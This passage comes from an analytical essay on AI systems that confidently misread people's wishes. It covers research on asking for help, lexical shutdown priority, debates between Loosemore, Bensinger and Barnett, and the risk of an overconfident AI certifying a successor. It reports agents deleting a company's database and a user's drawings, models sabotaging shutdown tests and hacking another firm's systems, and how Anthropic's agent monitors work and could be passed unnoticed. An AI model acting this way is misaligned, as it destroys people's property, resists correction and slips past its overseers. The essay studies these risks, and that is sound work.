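Both algorithms assume there is a way to measure unfamiliarity. Researchers have developed many detectors for it, mostly for tasks such as classifying images. In a project that began with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues tried some of these detectors in CoinRun, the game in which a program learned to run right instead of getting the coin, and in a maze game with a similar problem. The program could call on a mentor, another program they had trained on the altered levels.

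The sophisticated detectors were ineffective. The program did better with a much simpler rule, which was to ask for help if it had been working on a level for a while without finishing it. The detectors look for strange images, and they probably failed because a level with the coin in a new place looks almost exactly like a training level. The walls and monsters are familiar, and the coin's new position matters only because the two goals the program could have learned now require different actions.

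The time limit worked because a program with the wrong goal got stuck and used up its time. But an AI that confidently misreads a request often appears to succeed quickly. PocketOS's agent finished its deletion in nine seconds, and the architect's assistant reported a job well done. A time limit would have caught neither mistake, although a limit on how many files one command can delete might have caught the assistant's. The experiments also used video games and a mentor that already knew the answer, so they are better evidence about the detectors than about how well asking for help would work elsewhere.

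A simpler remedy is possible for language models, because they can be given a written warning. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as agents that use simulated tools, in tasks where a careless action could do harm. By default, the agents tended to act even when there were signs of danger. The researchers then added an instruction saying that the agent could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety scores rose by about 0.4 and helpfulness scores fell by 0.03.

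That is a good result for a few sentences of text. It suggests that some reckless behaviour comes from a habit of finishing tasks rather than from certainty that nothing will go wrong. Similarly, some coding agents ask more questions when their software makes asking easy. The wording probably matters, because an agent told to quit when it expects harm will continue by default, while one told to quit unless it can rule out harm needs a reason to go on.

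An agent that is wrongly sure will still think it has such a reason. If PocketOS's agent really believed the volume was part of staging, it might have concluded that it had ruled out harm to customers. Many failures could also remain after an average gain of 0.4 out of 3, and the tools were simulated, so nobody lost anything.

### Goals that leave some options unranked

The machines described so far are designed on the assumption that there is a right answer to what a person wants, though the machine might not know it. Sometimes there may be no such answer. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of a system that distributes doctors' time and laboratory tests, and so has to trade some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life or ability to have children. A utility function always ranks one result above the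 other or ranks them equally, but Eckersley argues that a person who hesitates may be torn between goods that have no rate of exchange.

His argument draws on results in population ethics, the part of philosophy concerned with comparing populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. In one of them, four plausible principles produce a circular ranking. The first is that it isn't worse to make everyone happier and add some extra people whose lives are worth living. The second is that a more equal population of the same size can be at least as good as an unequal one. The third is that a population is better than an equally large one if everyone in it is happier and welfare in it is equal. Together these imply that some vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small and very happy one. The fourth principle rules that out, so no complete ranking satisfies all four.

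Eckersley proposes that the machine leave some comparisons open. Where its comparisons form a circle, with A better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, it must leave at least two of them open. If it left only the last one open, the other three would settle it, because they imply that A is better than D.

A machine could instead give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of $n$ principles that form a circle, so their chances of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be $1/n$ or more. With four principles, there is at least one that the machine can't be more than 75% sure of satisfying. Eckersley suggests that such a machine should take the action most likely to be best only if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

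If a person has no ranking of two options, a machine has a reason to hesitate that doesn't disappear as it learns, because more data won't produce a ranking. The forced choices that Benavoli and colleagues criticise can still make it look as if the person has one. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a machine that has learned everything about a person no longer gains by asking her.

A machine has to do something when it meets two options it can't rank. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie, and he concedes that none is ideal. When asked, people miss important principles, and they can approve a series of reasonable steps that leads to a bad outcome.

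He also offers two conjectures. The first is that powerful machines with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower everyone else. The second is that powerful machines with uncertain goals won't do so unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either, and the problem of fully updated deference casts doubt on the second, since an uncertain machine may resist people simply to finish learning.

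Leaving options unranked would have done little for the architect, because she clearly preferred to keep her drawings and the assistant ranked the options in the wrong order. It is more useful when a machine's decisions affect people who disagree, because any single confident ranking would be wrong for some of them.

### Rules that confidence can't outweigh

Suppose a machine's utility function gives 1,000 units for obeying an order to shut down. If it estimates that finishing its task is worth 1,001, it will ignore the order. Designers can raise the figure, but a machine that overestimates the value of its plan by enough will still ignore the order.

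Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving shutdown *lexical priority*. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey the order, and considers the task's value only to break ties. No finite benefit to the task can then justify disobedience, even when the machine is confident in a misreading of what people want. The preference has to depend on what the person has just said. Otherwise the machine would always prefer to be shut down or always prefer to keep running, and would try to bring that about.

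They describe this as a theoretical solution and admit that a machine would find it hard to learn from data about people's choices. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take precedence over a user's. Even if a model accepts shutdown, someone has to order it in time, which nobody at PocketOS could have done.

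A rule can also forbid certain kinds of harm in advance. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes separating what a system tries to achieve from what it must never do. The limits would come from negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. Before acting, the system would predict whether an official body would judge that its plan violates one of these rights, and discard the plan if so. The body itself would decide only a small minority of cases.

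This proposal would have stopped the Outcome Pump from blowing up a building with someone inside, whatever its user had wished for. It may not have saved the drawings. Deleting another person's property violates her rights unless she agreed to it, and the assistant believed she had. Whether a plan counts as a violation sometimes depends on what the system has misread. The proposal is strongest where consent hardly matters, as with a plan that would kill large numbers of people.

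The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time during a long task, it suggests keeping choices clear and reversible so that work can continue. It calls for special caution just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. In most conversations, it advises making a reasonable attempt rather than asking.

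The advice about destructive actions is the most useful part for a system that is wrongly sure, because the system can recognise that a command deletes something even when it has no doubt that the user wants it deleted. But these rules describe how developers want a model to behave, and training doesn't reliably produce that behaviour. A Claude model deleted PocketOS's data three months after Anthropic published its constitution.

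### What too many questions do

Every remedy that makes a system ask more often takes up more of a person's attention. The formulas usually treat this burden as the same for every question, but people probably give worse answers to the hundredth question of the day than to the first.

Suppose the architect's assistant has to decide about 10,000 files. Ten are irreplaceable, and losing one does her 100,000 units of harm, while asking her a question does 10. The figures for how many files she catches are invented, but comparing them shows how they affect the total harm.

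| What the assistant does | Harm from questions | Irreplaceable files lost | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Asks about every file, and she skims and catches half | 100,000 | 5 | 600,000 |
| Asks about 200 files, including 8 of the 10, and she catches all 8 | 2,000 | 2 | 202,000 |

The assistant that asks about 200 files does best here, even though it misses two of the ten files that matter. Asking about every file would be better only if she caught at least nine of those ten while reading 10,000 questions. If she began to click "yes" without reading, her answers would no longer depend on what she wanted, and asking her would protect her no better than the random lightning in the off-switch game.

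This favours selective questions, but if the assistant picks the 200 files to ask about by how unsure it is, it may leave out the ones it is wrongly sure about. It could pick some by other signs, such as whether a file has a copy elsewhere or whether the command can be undone. Asking about a few randomly chosen files, as in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, would also help, because the answers would show how often the assistant is wrong when it would not otherwise have asked.

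Making mistakes reversible takes less of people's attention. If the assistant moved old files to cheap storage elsewhere for a year instead of deleting them, it would free the same space and hardly need to ask any questions. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way. Such safeguards protect people only against losses they notice in time. The architect might not have missed her drawings for several years, so she would still want the assistant to ask her before deleting them permanently.

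Software outside the model can enforce this division by letting an agent take any step that someone can undo and holding every other step until a person decides. The agent then has to stop at those steps however confident the model is. But the people who set up the software need to know which steps are irreversible and which of those the agent can take, as the token at PocketOS showed.

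## Would a system able to cause a catastrophe still make this mistake?

Remedies for confident misreading matter most if very powerful AI systems might still misread people badly. Some critics argue that a machine able to outwit everyone on Earth could surely also work out what people want. If they are right, AI systems may keep destroying files and databases by confidently misreading people, but no system able to cause a catastrophe would make that mistake.

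### The dopamine drip

In 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip, dopamine being a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a version in which the machine rewires people's brains so they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

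Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories contradict themselves. In them, the machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that kindness to people might mean doing something violent to them against their will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this. Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI that has learned to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He pointed out that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

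According to Loosemore, people find these stories plausible because they assume a machine that follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It may attach a degree of certainty to each conclusion, but once it has reached one, it never considers that its own reasoning might have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. He then lists what an intelligent machine would know about itself:

- Its abstract concepts don't match things in the world exactly.
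- New information can overturn what it believes.
- Its probabilities contain errors.
- Changes to its reasoning program can have unexpected effects on its conclusions.
- It has to cut its searches short, so an answer may depend on where it stopped.

A machine that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would be incoherent. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling it that its reasoning can fail and that the drip is a perfect example. He says the machine would have to reply "I don't care" for the story to work.

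He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take in as much context as possible. He has in mind a system in which many weak constraints shape every decision together, so that no single badly worded goal can take over. He notes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the rigid, logical kind, while about seven billion people are general intelligences of the other kind.

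That is a fair warning against confident predictions about machines nobody has built. It is less reassuring about overconfidence, which is common in human minds. The people who were badly overconfident about trivia questions all had the architecture that Loosemore recommends. He also predicts that a badly designed machine would repair itself, but to do so it would have to treat a mismatch with its programmers' intentions as a fault, and it might not.

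### A genie that knows and doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made this point against an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He grants that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant, but argues that its programmers have to write its goal at the start, while their understanding of human values is still imperfect. The machine may later understand those values better than they do, and may even know that they regret the goal they wrote, but that goal still determines what it does with the knowledge.

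The programmers might try to get round this by telling the machine to adopt better values once it is clever enough to work them out. Bensinger answers that they would have to code that instruction too, using whatever imperfect test of "better" they had at the time. MIRI's research agenda compares this with evolution. Sex evolved for reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

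Yudkowsky considered a more direct safeguard, code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. He thought this was a very good idea but doubted it would be enough. A machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains, and the programmers could also make mistakes in the checking code. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, and says designers could simply rank it low.

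Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different designs in mind. Loosemore is right if the machine must check with its programmers before every action, since rewiring them without asking would break that rule, but Yudkowsky is right if the machine tries to raise a score for satisfied programmers, since rewiring them raises the score. So neither argument applies to every superintelligent machine. Designers who choose the rule still have to define what counts as an action and as an honest answer from the programmers.

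Like the assistant that deletes the drawings because it only wants free space, Bensinger's genie hasn't misread anybody. If his account of the dopamine drip is correct, the drip would be a catastrophe, but a confident misreading wouldn't be the cause.

### A machine that cares and is mistaken

Loosemore and Bensinger both assume that a superintelligent machine would know what people want. Loosemore concludes that it would be safe, and Bensinger that it might be dangerous anyway. That assumption leaves out a machine that tries to give people what they want but is wrong about what that is and too sure of itself to find out.

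Loosemore's description of an infallible machine fits this one well, and his objection is convincing about the drip. Nearly everyone would protest, and a machine that cared what people wanted would treat the protests as evidence. Even a little doubt would be enough to stop it. But the objection works because the drip is so obviously horrible, and because the programmers in Loosemore's imagined conversation hear about the plan beforehand.

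Suppose instead that an AI in charge of public health takes "people want to be well" to mean that they want to be calm. It develops a drug that makes people calmer, and they take it willingly. Surveys improve and complaints fall. But if the drug also makes people less inclined to object to anything, complaints would fall whether or not people wanted to live this way. The AI knows that it can make mistakes, so it checks its conclusion against the surveys and complaints, which its own plan has changed, and becomes more confident. Nobody protests as they would against a dopamine drip, and the people best placed to see the problem are those who never took the drug.

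Knowing that one is fallible also doesn't show where one has gone wrong. The five facts on Loosemore's list apply to every conclusion the machine reaches, including the correct ones. Someone who knows that one in a hundred of their beliefs is false can't say which. They can still be careful when a lot depends on a belief, and a machine that did the same would ask before any drastic step. Loosemore is right that a sensible machine would behave this way, but a machine that can state that it is fallible won't necessarily act on that. Today's language models can explain that language models make mistakes, and PocketOS's agent explained why it should have checked before deleting the database, but only after it had deleted it.

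### What GPT-4's common sense showed

When Loosemore published his paper, no machine could discuss human happiness sensibly. By 2023, OpenAI's model GPT-4 could. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares should therefore think alignment is easier than they once thought.

Barnett distinguishes a machine that understands human values, but might lie about what it knows or say nothing, from one whose understanding people can use. In his reading, MIRI had considered it hard to produce an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask how good it is. It also generally does what people intend when their literal words would mean something else. Barnett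 contrasts this with Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, and with a talk in which Soares called the flooded room in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, but he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them harder to get into a machine's preferences, and that teaching a machine to predict those wishes doesn't make it share them. Soares pointed to the summary of one of his earlier papers, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them.

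Bensinger explained why a machine might learn to understand people much more easily than it learns to care about them. He said that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. Faulty reasoning about human psychology tends to come with faulty reasoning about biochemistry or economics, so a machine that is learning to be good at everything will have its errors about psychology corrected. A machine that cares less about human welfare can predict the economy just as well, so nothing corrects the lack of care.

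One commenter objected that developers choose what a machine is trained on, so if half of its training examples reward behaving well towards people, training will correct wrong preferences just as it corrects false beliefs. Bensinger answered that a machine with an unrelated goal could work out that good behaviour served that goal and behave well in every example, so training would have nothing to correct.

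Much of this exchange is about what MIRI's researchers meant years earlier, and most of the rest is about whether an AI would care what people want. The part relevant to confident misreading is about what an AI believes, and Barnett's evidence on that is strong. A model that can explain why nobody wants to live in a jar won't put people in jars thinking they would like it. Bensinger's argument supports the same conclusion, since a view about what people want is a belief, and an AI that holds a false belief should run into evidence against it.

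But a system can correct a false belief only if it encounters evidence against it. When the assistant deleted the old drawings, the folder disappeared, the drive had more space, and nothing it could observe showed that it had misunderstood the architect. It couldn't have learned what this architect wanted from its training text, which also contains nothing about how people would feel about a situation that nobody has yet been in.

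Soares also questioned whether judging outcomes as well as an ordinary person is good enough. He doesn't think ordinary people can directly name anything that would be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, though he allows that sufficiently careful people might specify such a goal indirectly. Barnett considers this an unreasonably high standard. Human-level judgement is good enough for guiding everyday requests, but it may not be for scoring plans when a planner searches through enormous numbers of strange ones. The planner will find the plans that the judge overrates, as happened in Bakshi and Bose's experiments with robots.

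### Would a dangerous system notice its own overconfidence?

Suppose an AI means well and understands people about as well as they understand each other, but is sometimes much too sure of itself. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, calls overconfidence in "early transformative AIs" a neglected and existential problem. Hua means the first systems powerful enough to change the world, which needn't be superintelligent. Without any bad intentions, they might build a dangerous technology or design new institutions that look safe but turn out to be disastrous. Hua also thinks overconfidence is a much more natural trait for an AI to end up with than elaborate deception. About 20 readers voted on whether they agreed with him, and they split almost evenly.

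One reader replied that this kind of AI isn't frightening, because a system dangerous enough to worry about would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct for it. Building something that could destroy the world is hard, and any system that managed it would have had to learn from many failures along the way. The correction is also very simple, since the system only has to lower its estimates.

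This objection is strong when a system quickly learns whether its judgements were right. If a system is 99.9% sure of a certain kind of judgement but is right 99% of the time, checking 1,000 of these judgements would reveal about ten mistakes, instead of the one its confidence implies. A system that writes software and runs tests all day could discover its overconfidence within hours.

Now suppose the system has made only five judgements of this kind. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, there is a 95% chance that all five were right, so it will probably notice no problem. Even if it is wrong one time in five, it has a 33% chance of a perfect record. Its record is even less informative about irreversible disasters, because the first one may leave nobody to learn from it. A system that has never caused one has the same clean record whether its chance of causing one next time is one in a million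 or one in ten.

So correction depends on feedback, and feedback is scarcest for actions that are new, rare or impossible to undo. The reader who made the objection partly accepts this, and said in later replies that the objection was about general overconfidence, not overconfidence only in subjects with little feedback. This removes much of the disagreement, but leaves open whether caution learned in one area carries over to another.

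A system that has often been too sure about software might conclude that it is probably too sure about people as well. Hua doubts this. He would like to use forecasting as a test of calibration, but he worries that an AI could become good at forecasting without becoming well calibrated about its own work. Averages can also hide overconfidence. For example, a system might make 1,000 judgements that somebody can check, of which 970 are right, and ten that nobody can check, of which five are right. If it learns to be 97% sure of every judgement, it will be perfectly calibrated on the ones that can be checked and badly overconfident about the other ten.

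Another reader pointed out that overconfidence makes an AI less capable, since it will pursue plans that are disastrous for itself. He expects early misaligned systems to fail partway through their attempts to take over, which would give people some warning. This is plausible for mistakes about how the world works. If an AI is too sure of its calculations for a rocket, the rocket blows up and the AI's project fails. But being too sure that people want the rocket doesn't interfere with the launch, so the pressures that make a system competent will tend to remove overconfidence about engineering long before they remove overconfidence about what people want.

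A third participant noted that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, and saw no reason why the first dangerous AI systems should be different. He guessed there was a roughly 30% chance that these systems would learn from their mistakes much less efficiently than people do. The argument that a dangerous AI would have fixed its overconfidence assumes that an AI must be well calibrated to be dangerous, and human history gives little support for that assumption.

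### When an AI judges its successor

Hua later offered a narrower version of his claim. People will probably use early powerful AI to help build superintelligence, and if that AI is too confident in its ability to make the superintelligence safe, the result could be a catastrophe.

Suppose a company asks its best AI to build and test a successor that does what people want. The AI takes this to mean what people approve of when asked. In all its tests, what people approved of was also what they wanted, so it reports that it is 99.9% sure the successor is safe. But the successor is far more persuasive than any earlier system. It can get people to approve of things they would otherwise have rejected, and doing so is the easiest way to reach its goal.

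Loosemore found it absurd that one machine could be both unstoppable and badly wrong about people, but his objection doesn't apply here because this case involves two machines. The first misunderstands what the company wants. It isn't unstoppable, and only needs its developers to trust its judgement. The second, which it builds, is unstoppable but may understand people perfectly well. It may even know that its builder was wrong, but that mistake has already made approval its goal, and Bensinger's argument explains why knowing better need not change what it does.

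Most of the circumstances in which feedback fails also apply when an AI judges a successor. Each successor is new, the AI will have built few before, and releasing one may be irreversible. Shah and colleagues made an exception for research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology, and that exception would cover a successor whose goal is slightly wrong.

According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" is AL4, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reaches at least AL3, where it does large pieces of a task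 under close human direction, in more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic says that Claude doesn't operate fully autonomously in any area of research the company measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's involvement. Mint also calls the index a prototype, which Anthropic compiled from its own work records, including Slack messages. A company's count of its own work is weaker evidence than an outside measurement, and a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily include a quarter of the important decisions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't think it had doubled the speed yet. The Decoder's *Anthropic says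 Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an earlier account in which Anthropic saw itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction.

So Claude doesn't yet decide whether its successors are safe to release, but it does a growing share of the work people would rely on to decide, and they have less and less time to look at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated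 review. People see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

These precautions are serious and go far beyond what PocketOS had. Mint reports the system is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An agent with a mistaken idea of what people want from the next model might do nothing that looks like either. It would write sensible code, run its tests honestly and report the results accurately, but it would be testing for the wrong things.

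Developers could also end up selecting for overconfidence. A well-calibrated AI might report that it doesn't know how to make the next system safe and needs more time. One participant in the discussion of Hua's claim worried that a company in a race might retrain such an AI until it agreed to go ahead. Hua hopes that a calibrated AI would give this warning and help people slow down, but it could only do so if people listened.

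### What a catastrophe would need

A confident misreading can cause a catastrophe only if five things are true at once. If any of them is false, the loss is smaller or there is none.

| Condition | Is it met now? |
|---|---|
| The system misreads what people want | Often, especially when an instruction leaves something out |
| It is highly confident in that reading | Probably often, though researchers can't measure confidence about wishes as well as they can about facts |
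| It has enough power to harm many people | In part |
| The harm is irreversible, or too fast for anyone to stop | For many actions on computers, yes; for harm on a large scale, less clearly |
| Nothing outside the system stops it | Sometimes |

The third condition has changed fastest. An assistant that can only delete files on one drive can't cause a catastrophe, however badly it misreads its user. But Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents that can do that can reach systems their users never gave them access to. Such a hack is still far from irreversible harm to large numbers of people, and so are the accidents known so far, such as the one at PocketOS.

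The fourth condition is easier to meet when the harm is to data than when it is to people. A program can empty a database in seconds, but harming many people usually takes many steps in the physical world, over days or months, and somebody may notice. Releasing a flawed successor could be an exception, since it might take a single decision and the harm might come only after the successor was in use everywhere.

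Outside checks vary widely. Anthropic screens its own agents' actions, as described above. Users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, used to approve actions one by one. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that from 14 August most subscribers would get an automatic mode by default, in which a classifier approves most actions. In many cases, then, one AI is checked by another, which may well be safer than a person who clicks "yes" without reading.

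Such a check adds less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one bad plan in ten. A second, equally accurate reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to one in a hundred. A copy of the first reviewer that misreads people in the same way would miss the same plans, so the figure would stay at one in ten. Models that learned from similar text and similar human ratings could share a misreading even if different companies built them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems comparable to its own employees'. People who didn't build the system, and whose idea of what the public wants comes from other sources, are more likely to catch a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

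The five conditions also tend to occur together. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being met and they were independent, all five would be met once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that in one case in ten a rushed developer gives a system great power, lets it act irreversibly and drops the outside check, and that in other cases none of these three things happens. Each condition still has a one-in-ten chance, but if the other two remain independent, all five are now met once in 1,000 cases, a hundred times as often. The numbers are made up, but the link between the conditions is realistic, because competition that leads a company to trust its AI with more also leaves it less time to check what the AI has understood.
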